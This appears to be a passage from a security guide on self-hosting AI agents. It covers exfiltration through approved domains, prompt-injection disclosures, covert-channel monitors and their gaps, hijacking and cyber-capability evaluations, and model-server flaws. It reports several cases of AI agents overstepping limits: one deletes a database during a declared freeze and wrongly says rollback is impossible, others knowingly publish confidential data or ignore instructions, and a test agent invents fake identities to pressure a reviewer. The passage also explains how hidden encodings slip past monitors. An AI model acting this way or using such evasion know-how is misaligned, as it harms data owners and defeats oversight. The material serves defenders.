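| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

Warnings in the prompt were clearly inadequate, since more than half of the attacks still succeeded with both in place. The model tried to send the secret in every run, and the allowlist blocked it each time. But the researchers used a collection server whose domain was obviously not on the list, so the result doesn't apply to an attacker who receives data at an approved domain. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention compromised legitimate sites and redirects on trusted ones as ways around an allowlist.

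The other zero results are less convincing. The block on suspicious addresses rejects any path containing "collect", which was in the test's own collection address, so a less obvious address might have got through. The two content filters inspect finished requests and have no obvious way to change what the model writes, yet the share of runs with an attempt fell from 100 percent to 23.3 percent with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when such monitoring is active, but they don't explain how the model could have detected it. Even if these results are sound, zero leaks in 30 runs is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 10 percent.

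The setup also favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the prompt, the standing instructions were minimal, and the only model was a small one from 2024. Larger models might refuse more often, but Lan and colleagues argue that they might also comply more often because they are better at following instructions and using tools. They tested no larger models, but researchers have since extracted data from commercial assistants that run on far more capable ones.

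### Approved domains that led elsewhere

All of these cases are researchers' demonstrations on vendor-hosted products. A self-hosted harness with similar tools could have the same faults.

In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's agent platform Agentforce. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives it a severity score of 9.4. An outsider could hide instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent could follow them and send customer data to a domain on Salesforce's allowlist. That domain had expired, and anyone could have bought it for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). As Salesforce Ben explains, an expired domain keeps its trusted status when an attacker acquires it. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce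 AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September Salesforce had secured the domain again and was enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. A year later Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported that Agentforce had again exposed customer data, through DNS.

Data can leave through an approved domain even when the company that approved it still owns it. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, published in October 2025, examines the sandbox in which Claude runs code. The default network setting was called "Package managers only", but its list of approved domains also included Anthropic's own API. A malicious document could cause Claude to upload a user's data to that API under the attacker's account, in files of up to 30 MB. Claude refused many of the researcher's attempts before one worked reliably. The suggested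 fix is to limit the sandbox's API access to the logged-in user's account. Anthropic first closed the report as out of scope, then said on 30 October that it should not have done so.

*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, January 2026) describes an attack by the security company Prompt Armor that used the same approved domain in another Anthropic product. An enterprise creates a similar opening if it lets its self-hosted agents send difficult questions to an outside model. A proxy can close it by replacing any key in the request with the enterprise's own, so that uploads can only reach the enterprise's account.

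An approved service may also pass data on to an unapproved destination. Varonis found a flaw of this kind in the enterprise search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The page allowed browsers to load images only from certain hosts, including Bing. But Bing could fetch an image from an address supplied in the request, and that address could contain text from the user's mailbox. After a single click on a genuine Microsoft link, the data went through Bing to the attacker's server. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and that Varonis had presented a proof of concept, with no observed exploitation.

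On 3 December, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) disclosed three more attacks on Copilot, none of which needed a click. The malicious email could sit unopened in the inbox until Copilot retrieved it while answering a legitimate request. In one attack, the data again left through Bing, inside an image address, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). The other two used code and a link to a saved file, and a documented block on the sandbox's outbound traffic failed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft patched all three between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers know of no real attacks. However, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to use the technique against AI agents.

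An administrator who approves a domain should therefore find out who owns it, whether outsiders can hold accounts there, and whether it will fetch or forward things for anyone who asks. The answers can change, so the allowlist needs regular review.

### Disclosure without an attacker

An agent with permission to publish can also disclose secrets by doing its job badly. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports an experiment by Cyberhaven, which sells data-security software. Agents running on five models had to write and publish a report on six months of product performance. They had access to internal documents, including board materials and customer data labelled confidential.

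Confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs. The three open-weight models disclosed it in 57 of their 60 runs, and the other two models in 30 of 40. In 16 of the open-weight runs, entire confidential files became public. The agents often identified the information as confidential during the task and published it anyway.

The agents could ask a simulated user for permission, but the user always told them to use their own judgement. In 69 of the 87 disclosures, the agent never raised the relevant material with the user, and in 54 it published before receiving any reply. An approval step is of little use if the agent decides what to mention and can publish without an answer. The harness should hold each publication for approval and show the approver the exact text and files.

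The experiment covered one simulated company and one task, with a user who never refused, so 87 percent isn't an estimate for ordinary deployments. Human reviewers checked 29 runs and confirmed that confidential information had become public in all of them. LeadDev describes a study in which more capable agents leaked more internal information, partly because they are good at finding and combining it.

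### How much fits through

A limit on the size or number of requests slows a leak down. How much this helps depends on what the attacker wants.

Programs often write binary data in base64, which uses 64 ordinary characters. Each character carries up to log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so k bits need

n = ⌈k / 6⌉ characters

where the brackets mean rounding up. A 256-bit encryption key needs 43 characters, the length of the search query "how to renew a passport online from Germany".

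For larger amounts, suppose a search tool accepts queries of up to 1,500 characters. Each query can then carry 1,500 × 6 / 8 = 1,125 bytes. Sending D bytes at r queries a minute takes

t = ⌈D / 1,125⌉ / r minutes

With a limit of ten queries a minute:

| Data | Size | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 1 | A single query |
| A folder of contracts | 1 MB | 889 | 89 minutes |
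| Customer database | 100 MB | 88,889 | 6 days |
| Document archive | 10 GB | 8.9 million | 1.7 years |

Compression would shorten these times, but the limit still makes stealing an archive very slow, and somebody has a good chance of noticing hundreds of long, meaningless searches. Cutting the maximum query to 100 characters would stretch the theft of a megabyte from 89 minutes to about 22 hours, but the key would still fit in one query, so the limit does not protect it.

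The limit has to count bytes as well as requests. At 30 MB per upload, the maximum in Embrace The Red's demonstration, the whole customer database would fit in four requests.

A short string can expose far more data than it contains. A stolen password, for example, can give access to an entire database. OneDrive can also create download links that need no separate login, so an attacker who obtains one through a prompt injection can download the file it points to (Willison, 2026). The download then comes from Microsoft's servers, so the agent's rate limit doesn't apply. The best way to protect such strings is to keep them out of the prompt, for instance with a proxy that adds credentials itself.

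### Data hidden in ordinary output

Someone reviewing outgoing messages might notice a block of 43 random characters. A hidden encoding instead puts the data in details that readers ignore. A message might contain invisible characters, or a Cyrillic "о" that looks the same as the Latin letter. One space after a full stop could stand for 0 and two spaces for 1. The choice between "big" and "large" can also carry one bit, but a 256-bit key would need 256 such choices, enough to fill a long report. The timing of messages can carry data too.

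None of the product attacks above needed a hidden encoding, because simpler routes were open. The split-secret results in the Silent Egress experiments suggest that elaborate instructions also fail more often. But an agent that can run code could use a program to do the encoding, so hidden encoding is realistic for a determined attacker who faces good filters.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor meant to stop data from leaving through allowed channels. It is designed for cases where an attacker already controls what the agent sends, but not the machine that runs the monitor. All outgoing text passes through a single checkpoint with ten stages. Some stages detect suspicious content, some rewrite the message to remove any hidden data, and the rest limit the rate and timing of messages.

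To test it, Metere wrote programs that hide random bits in messages and others that try to recover them afterwards. If X is a hidden bit and Y is the receiver's reading of it, the remaining capacity of the channel is their mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over the possible values of both bits. The result is 1 if the receiver recovers every bit and 0 if it does no better than guessing. Metere ran 20 trials for each text encoding.

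| Encoding | Default settings | All stages enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, text-direction marks, look-alike letters, order of data fields | Removed | Removed |
| Extra spaces, repeated punctuation, choice of synonyms, base64 | Flagged in every trial, but let through intact | Removed or blocked |
| Timing of messages | Not tested | Removed by sending on a fixed schedule |

An enterprise that keeps the monitor's default settings therefore gets an alarm for the second row but no barrier. Metere chose these defaults so that the monitor wouldn't damage legitimate messages on the first day. Administrators are supposed to study the alarms for a while, then enforce the remaining stages for each destination.

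The monitor also keeps a budget of suspicious bits for each destination. It estimates how many bits a message could hide, counting 6 for each base64 character, and delays or cancels further messages once the budget is used up. At 10 bits an hour, a 256-bit key would take about 26 hours to leak and a megabyte about 91 years. Unlike a limit on requests, a budget this small slows the theft of a key, but only if the monitor recognises the encoding.

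#### What gets through, and at what price

An allowed channel can always carry some hidden data. As Metere acknowledges, an agent can convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message. The monitor rounds the average brightness of each outgoing image to one of eight levels, so each image can still carry up to 3 bits, enough to send a 256-bit key in 86 images. By default, it removes data from the two lowest bits of each colour value, but data in the third bit survives. Text in interactive elements such as buttons bypasses the checkpoint.

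Word choice is the hardest encoding to remove because the monitor's fixed rules cover only listed synonyms and constructions. A language model can optionally rephrase the entire message, which should remove more hidden data, but Metere did not include this stage in his measurements. The monitor relies mainly on rewriting because, as he notes, researchers have devised text encodings that are provably undetectable.

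Metere lists the monitor's drawbacks but does not measure them. Sending on a fixed schedule delays every message. Rephrasing adds delay and expense, and the text could contain an injection aimed at the rephrasing model. Harmless attachments and random identifiers can use up the budget. Full enforcement may also damage legitimate content such as long code blocks and formatted tables. It would be a poor fit for a coding agent, since changing the indentation in Python code can break it.

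The results warrant some caution because Metere's company, Enclawed, sells the monitor and he wrote the attacks. The full removal of hidden text applies only to the encodings he chose, and an attacker who knows the design could invent another.

#### Comparison with data-loss-prevention filters

Many enterprises already have data-loss-prevention (DLP) filters, which search outgoing content for known kinds of sensitive data, such as card numbers, keys in common formats and passages from registered documents. These filters help prevent accidental leaks and crude theft.

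| What leaves | DLP filter | Metere's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A key in plain text | Blocked if its format is on the list | Blocked if it looks like a credential |
| The same key in base64 | Missed unless the filter decodes it | Flagged; blocked under full enforcement |
| The key in invisible characters | Usually missed | Removed |
| The key in a choice of synonyms | Missed | Flagged; removed under full enforcement if the rules cover those words |
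| A confidential sales figure in a new sentence | Missed unless somebody has registered the figure | Missed unless the figure carries a tag |

Some DLP filters also check for randomness. One in the Silent Egress experiments blocked values of more than ten characters whose entropy, a measure of how varied the characters are, was above 4 bits per character. But the entropy of a string of n characters can't exceed log₂ n, so a string of 16 characters or fewer never crosses that threshold. The researchers' 20-character sample key, `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, has an entropy of about 3.8, so it would have passed too. A filter that checks each request separately also can't catch secrets that leave in pieces, so Lan and colleagues recommend correlating requests.

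The last row of the table resembles many of the disclosures in Cyberhaven's experiment, in which agents worked confidential information into newly written text. Such a report goes to an approved destination and contains no key or hidden data. Metere's monitor would not stop this leak, because it is designed to preserve a message's meaning, which here includes the confidential information. For a task like this, it is safer to give the agent a folder that contains only material the company is willing to publish.

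## What harm can a model with tools do inside the boundary?

An agent can do serious damage without sending anything out of the enterprise. If it deletes a customer database, the command goes from the harness to a server on the same network, where the egress rule doesn't apply. Single tenancy doesn't help either, because no other tenant is involved. Matsuoka lists the conditions for destruction by a compromised agent: a dormant instruction, something that activates it, authority to act, a target within reach and a failed recovery. The list does not include a route to the internet, and an agent can do the same damage by mistake without the first two conditions.

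### Deleted and altered records

A database tool logs in with an account, and the database carries out any command that the account's rights allow. If the bank's assistant has a read-only account for the payments database, the database will reject a deletion, whatever led the model to write one. If the account had write access, the same command would succeed.

In July 2025 a hosted coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing. The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin restored the data. Nobody had attacked the agent, and blocking its internet access would not have prevented the deletion.

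Altered records can be worse than deleted ones because people may not notice the change. Suppose an agent tidying supplier records changes forty bank account numbers. The database still works, and each nightly backup copies the wrong numbers. By the time a supplier complains, the company may have overwritten its last clean backup.

Matsuoka warns that an agent whose account can change backups or recovery settings may damage them along with the data. Restoring a backup can also bring back the cause of the damage if the backup includes agent memory that already contained the malicious instruction.

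### Credentials and colleagues

Credentials often allow much more than the task requires. Suppose the bank gives its assistant one account for the whole payments system, because setting up an account for each task is tedious. When an analyst asks why some payments failed, the assistant finds a stuck batch and resubmits it, and several merchants get paid twice. The log shows a valid account using a permitted function, so a security team has little reason to investigate.

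Matsuoka describes a company that uses the same agent on developers' laptops, on the machines that build and test its software, and for cloud administration. The same malicious email reaches all of them. An agent that can only draft text may pass on the email's instruction but does no direct damage, while one with cloud credentials could delete stored files. Approving a model once for the whole company is therefore a mistake.

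An agent can also disclose data to employees who have no right to it, either through search results or by writing it somewhere many people can read. For example, it might summarise a personnel complaint in a ticket open to the whole engineering department, or copy a salary file to a shared drive while working on it. Its final answer could still look harmless, so Singapore AISI (2026), the country's AI safety institute, recommends examining everything an agent does during a task as well as the result. It also points out that an agent that fails at its task can appear safe because it leaks nothing, so a test should score competence and data handling separately.

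### How readily agents follow planted instructions

An outsider can cause any of these harms if the agent follows a prompt injection. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this agent hijacking and has measured it since early 2025. In its first experiments, CAISI planted instructions to send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, or to email a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. An agent with no internet access could still send the phishing emails if the recipients were colleagues.

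Those experiments used a Claude model from 2024. The strongest known attack succeeded in 11 percent of cases, and the best attack written for that model succeeded in 81 percent. An outsider who can email a support desk can usually try more than once. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate over several tasks rose from 57 to 80 percent.

In September 2025 NIST published CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, as a self-hosting enterprise would. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. The US models in the evaluation included GPT-5-mini, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran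 malware and gave away login credentials. The ratio does not show how often the attacks worked, since the DeepSeek rate would be 6 percent if the US rate were 0.5 percent, and 60 percent if it were 5 percent.

The result for DeepSeek no longer describes the best open-weight models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) tested a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. The agents worked in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hid four malicious tasks in these three places and had 31 publicly known attacks to choose from. For each model and each combination of task and hiding place, it picked the attack that worked best in trial runs, then measured how well that attack worked in new scenarios. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

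CAISI also used an automated system that keeps refining an attack against one particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but fewer than the closed US models. CAISI concluded only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. That caution seems about right, because this part of the testing covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs.

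Part of the remaining gap may come from filters. CAISI tested the US models with their developers' filters on and the open-weight models without any, because that is how an enterprise would receive them. An enterprise can add its own filters. A fine-tuned or heavily compressed derivative of GLM-5.2 may not be as robust as the 8-bit version that CAISI tested.

Open weights also help the attacker prepare. Anyone can download the model an enterprise uses and practise attacks on it privately, without an account that a provider could suspend. The attacker may not need to know which model the enterprise uses. CAISI found in later work that attacks developed against robust models tend to work on weaker ones, though attacks transfer less often in the other direction.

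Agents can also disregard the instructions of their legitimate users. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, because this led to correct answers. An agent may likewise disregard a standing instruction not to touch the production database if touching it is the easiest way to finish the job.

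### Other machines on the internal network

An agent that can open connections inside the company may reach machines unrelated to its task. It might use a password left in a configuration file or exploit a flaw in an old server. Its skill at this matters whether it acts by mistake or on an attacker's instructions, so tests of intrusion ability give an idea of what an internal network has to withstand.

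*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, used a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and an attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, much as an enterprise's own agent would, and can use up to 100 million tokens per run.

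Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models at the time. The steps are not equal units of work, as TechInformed notes, and the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. So an average of 17 doesn't mean Kimi K3 did half the work. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, a result that the average doesn't show and that should worry a defender most.

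If that one-in-ten rate were exact, seven attempts would give a 52 percent chance of at least one complete success, and 22 attempts would give 90 percent:

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52 and 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

Ten runs are too few to establish the rate, though, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

The simulation is also easier than a well-run company network. Nobody was defending it, actions that would set off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had built in an attack path. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended enterprise systems when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Many internal networks probably fit that description, since companies tend to concentrate their defences at the network's edge.

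Newer open-weight models are stronger in at least some respects. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and found it can build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

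| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | GLM-5.2: 11; Kimi K3: 17 | Leading US models in July: 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | Two most capable models in earlier tests: 6 and 7 of 10 |
| Flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine for which the model built an exploit that runs any code | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Most capable models: 20 of 41 on average |
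| Irregular's multi-stage attacks, completed at least once | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set of tests |
| Anthropic's test of working exploits | GLM-5.3: 12% of attempts | Mythos: 14% |

GLM-5.3 comes close to a closed model in the last row but is far behind in the row above. The two rows use different closed models and different tests, but writing one exploit is also a different skill from running a long operation across many machines. Open-weight models are improving at long operations too. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 could keep track of an attack across several systems and recover from failures, whereas GLM-5.2 often stalled at an early stage. Kimi K3 still solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set of tests.

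Estimates vary of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with the best closed models on an index from the research group Epoch AI. AsiaOne reports a NIST estimate of around four months. On The Last Ones, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older. A security team can therefore use today's closed models as a rough forecast of what its self-hosted agent may be able to do by next summer.

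The model is unlikely to refuse to attack. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that Irregular gave it, and Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's select committee on China say in a joint report that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

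The committee also relays public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days this autumn, using a Chinese penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker was an outsider with their own copy of a model, so the case doesn't show what a bank's own agent might do. But it suggests that open-weight models can already help people break into real, presumably well-funded networks as well as simulated ones.

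### Code that later runs elsewhere

Developers merge a coding agent's code into products that run outside the boundary, on public web servers or customers' phones. If the code lacks a permission check, attackers can exploit that flaw wherever the product runs, and the network rules around the agent won't stop them.

Such flaws can result from ordinary errors or prompt injection. Some researchers have also asked whether a model's training can make its code less secure when a task involves particular subjects. In the best-known test, reported in November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 fifty programming tasks and varied the background, such as who the software was for or where it would run. Each task had 121 variations, and each variation was run five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

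When the prompt contained no politically sensitive detail, 19 percent of R1's programs had serious vulnerabilities. The share rose to 27.2 percent when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a movement banned in China. CrowdStrike suggested that the insecure code might be a side effect of training R1 to follow Chinese political rules, and did not think that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write it.

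CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such risks. Its figures may also not apply to current models, since R1 dates from January 2025. The Tibet result is one of the most extreme of many. With 250 prompts per variation, the gap of 8.2 percentage points is only about 2.2 times its standard error, and one or two increases of that size would be expected by chance among 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike's case is stronger than this single figure because it reports the effect for politically sensitive subjects as a group, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

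For most enterprises, R1's baseline rate of vulnerable code matters more than the increase caused by politically sensitive wording. Out of a thousand programs, R1 would produce 190 vulnerable ones without that wording and about 82 more with it. A company that checks only its politically sensitive projects would miss most of the flaws.

A company that works in such areas can run the comparison on its own model, with and without the sensitive details. It would need about 410 programs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent. The House committee warns that the security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. This paired test would check for such differences in the subjects the company works on.

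### One planted instruction at the bank

Suppose the bank's coding agent can write to a code repository and to the ticket system where staff record faults. The agent has no internet access, and its model runs on the bank's own server. Customers can report problems through a web form that creates tickets automatically. Someone submits a complaint about the mobile app and hides an instruction in the text.

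1. The complaint enters through a channel that the bank wants to keep open. The egress block does not apply to incoming text.
2. A developer asks the agent to fix the fault. The agent reads the ticket and, in the bad case, follows the hidden instruction. It repairs the fault but also weakens a check in the app's login code.
3. The agent copies the instruction into a notes file in the repository, which coding agents read whenever they start work, and into several other tickets. Deleting the original complaint would no longer remove it.
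4. The build system automatically compiles and tests the proposed change. Many companies do this before anyone reviews the code, so text from a stranger has now influenced a program that runs on a machine the agent has no account on. That machine may hold passwords for other systems, and it may have internet access.
5. A reviewer looks at the change. The summary describes the repair accurately and leaves out the login check. If the reviewer is in a hurry, or if the agent is allowed to approve its own changes, the code goes into the next release.
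6. The bank publishes the app. Attackers can now get into customers' accounts through the normal login page, and the data leaves as ordinary app traffic.

The agent never connects to the internet at any point, and the log of blocked connections stays empty.

An agent could realistically use the build system to reach other systems. The Last Ones also includes an attack on a build system, shortly before the final theft of data. Reviewers won't always stop malicious code either. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, quotes the UK AI Security Institute on a test agent that tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, although nobody had told it to deceive people. That agent ran on a closed model and had internet access, but the bank's agent could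 do something similar on a smaller scale by posting reassuring comments in the ticket system.

How far the instruction spreads depends on how many other agents read what this one writes. Suppose the bank also has agents that sort tickets. On average, each compromised ticket agent passes the instruction to a = 0.6 other ticket agents and b = 0.5 coding agents. Each compromised coding agent passes it to c = 0.5 ticket agents and d = 0.5 other coding agents. Within either group alone the instruction would die out, because each agent passes it to fewer than one other. But the two groups also infect each other, so the number of newly compromised agents eventually grows in each round by a factor of

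ρ = (a + d)/2 + √( ((a − d)/2)² + bc ) = 0.55 + √(0.0025 + 0.25) ≈ 1.05

If the factor is above 1, the instruction keeps spreading on average. If the bank stops coding agents from reading text that ticket agents wrote, b becomes zero and the factor falls to 0.6. These numbers are invented, but in Matsuoka's own example the factor similarly drops from 1.092 to 0.381 once the company isolates its agents and controls what they can store.

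In evidence up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no public case of a dormant instruction being planted and later causing large-scale destruction. Each step has occurred separately, some only in experiments and others in real incidents.

If the bank does discover the weakened login check, it needs to correct the code, the published app, the notes file, the copied tickets and the memory of every agent that read them. It also needs to replace any passwords that the build machine held. The cleanup will be much easier if the agent that read the complaint has its own account in the repository and the ticket system, because the bank can then list everything that agent wrote afterwards.

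## How can the model server itself be attacked?

When a company rents access to a model, the provider checks who is calling it, patches the software, keeps logs and filters some harmful requests. An enterprise that hosts the model becomes responsible for all four, and model servers do little of this by default. Blocking egress doesn't replace these protections, because most attacks on a model server arrive through incoming connections.

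### Duties the operator inherits

The enterprise first has to know which model servers it has. *Why Self-Managed AI Models Are Blind Spots* (Palo Alto Networks, 2025) points out that IT staff can see managed models in central administration tools, whereas any developer can install a model on a virtual machine without telling anyone. Palo Alto Networks sells software that finds such models, but the problem is real, because IT staff can't patch servers they don't know about.

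Managed services also tend to include safety filters and some vetting of the models they offer. A self-hosting enterprise has to provide both itself. The best place for a filter is a gateway in front of the model server, because anyone who calls the server directly bypasses a filter in the chat page.

Logs should record who called the model, when, and which version they used. Recording full prompts makes investigations easier but creates a second copy of any company secrets in them, so prompt logs need the same protection as the documents staff paste in.

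### Servers open to the internet

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Its local interface has no login, so opening it to the network gives every caller full use of it. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November found 7,675 Ollama servers open to the internet. On 4,209 of them (54.8 percent), the list of installed models contained signs that strangers had accessed them. On 1,817 servers, for example, someone had loaded models from a bare IP address. Some visitors may have been harmless, but a stranger who can add a model can also copy the company's own models.

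Broader counts are much higher. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) relays a count by Mysterium VPN of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2 percent of which required a login at the web level. Censys (2026), which scans the internet and sells the results, found that exposed AI infrastructure grew by 63 percent in nine months. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) puts the total at 267,915 servers in July, but 113,926 of those run n8n, a workflow tool that is not a model server. Rapid7's figure is the most useful of the three because Rapid7 studied one model server product and looked for signs of access. None of the counts shows how many of the machines belong to enterprises.

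### Routes that the key does not guard

In vLLM, setting an API key, which works like a password, protects only some of the server's many routes, the web paths for functions such as chatting, checking the server's health or pausing it. Chaudary (2026), in *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, set a key and tested which routes still answered without it.

| Route | Key sent | Result |
|---|---|---|
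| `/v1/chat/completions` | No | Refused |
| `/v1/chat/completions` | Yes | Answered |
| `/invocations` | No | Answered |
| `/metrics` | No | Answered |

Chaudary ran the unmodified authentication code from vLLM 0.33.0 in front of stand-in routes that returned fixed text, rather than in front of a full server with a model. The test therefore shows that the key check lets the request through, but not what a real server would do next.

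vLLM's *Security* documentation fills that gap. It states that the key protects only paths beginning with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`, and that `/invocations` gives access to the same model functions without a key. Other unprotected routes can pause the server, abort other people's requests or update the model's weights. The documentation did not list `/metrics` on 24 October, although Chaudary quotes it as doing so. The result is still what one would expect, because that path begins with none of the four prefixes.

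This behaviour is documented, not a bug, but it is easy to miss. *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, records an actual bug in the same place that let callers bypass the key altogether from version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 fixed it.

vLLM recommends placing a reverse proxy, a web server that receives requests and forwards them, in front of the model server. The proxy should forward only the routes that users need and add its own login, rate limits and logs. In Chaudary's test, a proxy with such an allowlist blocked both open routes. The model server must then accept connections only from the proxy, or callers can go around it.

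The proxy does not cover vLLM's other ports. When vLLM spreads a model over several machines, the machines exchange unencrypted messages and don't check who is connecting. PyTorch, the library vLLM is built on, may open a port to the whole network even when vLLM runs on one machine. A firewall should therefore block all incoming connections except those to the server's main port and those to internal ports from machines that share the model.

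A caller with a valid key can also misuse the server. vLLM accepts requests that include the web address of an image, which the server then fetches. Without restrictions, a caller could use this to reach an internal service or the cloud metadata address. One vLLM setting limits the permitted domains, and another stops the server from following redirects. An egress rule also helps if it covers internal destinations as well as the internet.

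Overloading the server is even easier. By default, a single request can ask vLLM for up to 16,384 separate answers, but the documentation suggests a limit of 64 or 128 for public servers. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes a flaw in versions 0.10.2 through 0.24.x that let callers without a login exhaust the server's memory.

### Flaws that let an attacker run code

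More serious flaws let an attacker run programs on the server, with access to its prompts, weights and credentials. Many occur in code that decodes a request before the model processes it. *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes how vLLM's error message for an invalid image revealed where data was stored in memory. This made it much easier to exploit a second flaw, in an image decoder. GitLab rates the combination 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but notes that it affects only servers running a video model.

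Another common cause is unsafe deserialisation. Programs often convert objects to bytes for transmission and rebuild them on arrival. With Python's Pickle format, rebuilding an object can run code chosen by the sender. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* reports unsafe deserialisation in vLLM, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-537* (2026) reports it in SGLang, another widely used model server. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) describes a different SGLang flaw, which lets a remote attacker inject Python code.

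Optional components give attackers more ways in. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes a flaw in the part of llama.cpp that spreads a model over several machines. According to Faisal's *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026), the llama.cpp developers released the fix on 24 November, two days before the flaw was publicly disclosed. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports a flaw in LMCache, a caching add-on, that had no fix in October.

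| Software | Affected versions | Fix | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 | Serves a video model | NVD, GitLab |
| vLLM | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 | 0.11.1 | Attacker has access to the API | OSV |
| SGLang | Before 0.5.10 | 0.5.10 | Attacker can reach the component that divides work among servers | OSV |
| SGLang | 0.5.10 through 0.5.22 | A version outside this range | Attacker can reach the server | OffSeq |
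| llama.cpp | b11450 to before b12658 | b12658 | Optional multi-machine component is running | ThreatRoundup |
| LMCache | Not limited to particular versions in the report | None in October | Its multiprocess server listens on a network address | The Hacker News |

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published six more SGLang flaws on 30 July. Several allow code execution. One exposes API keys when the operator has set only an administrator key, and another lets a caller copy all the model's weights when no key is set. CERT/CC could not coordinate with the project's maintainers, and no patches were available at the time. It advised operators to keep the server off untrusted networks, switch off unused functions and disable the Pickle-based messaging.

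A count of published flaws is a poor way to choose between servers, because a well-audited project will have more of them. The bypass of vLLM's key, for instance, was found in a source-code audit. How quickly the maintainers respond to reports is a better guide, and the evidence from July suggests that SGLang does worse on that measure.

#### The NEAR AI breach

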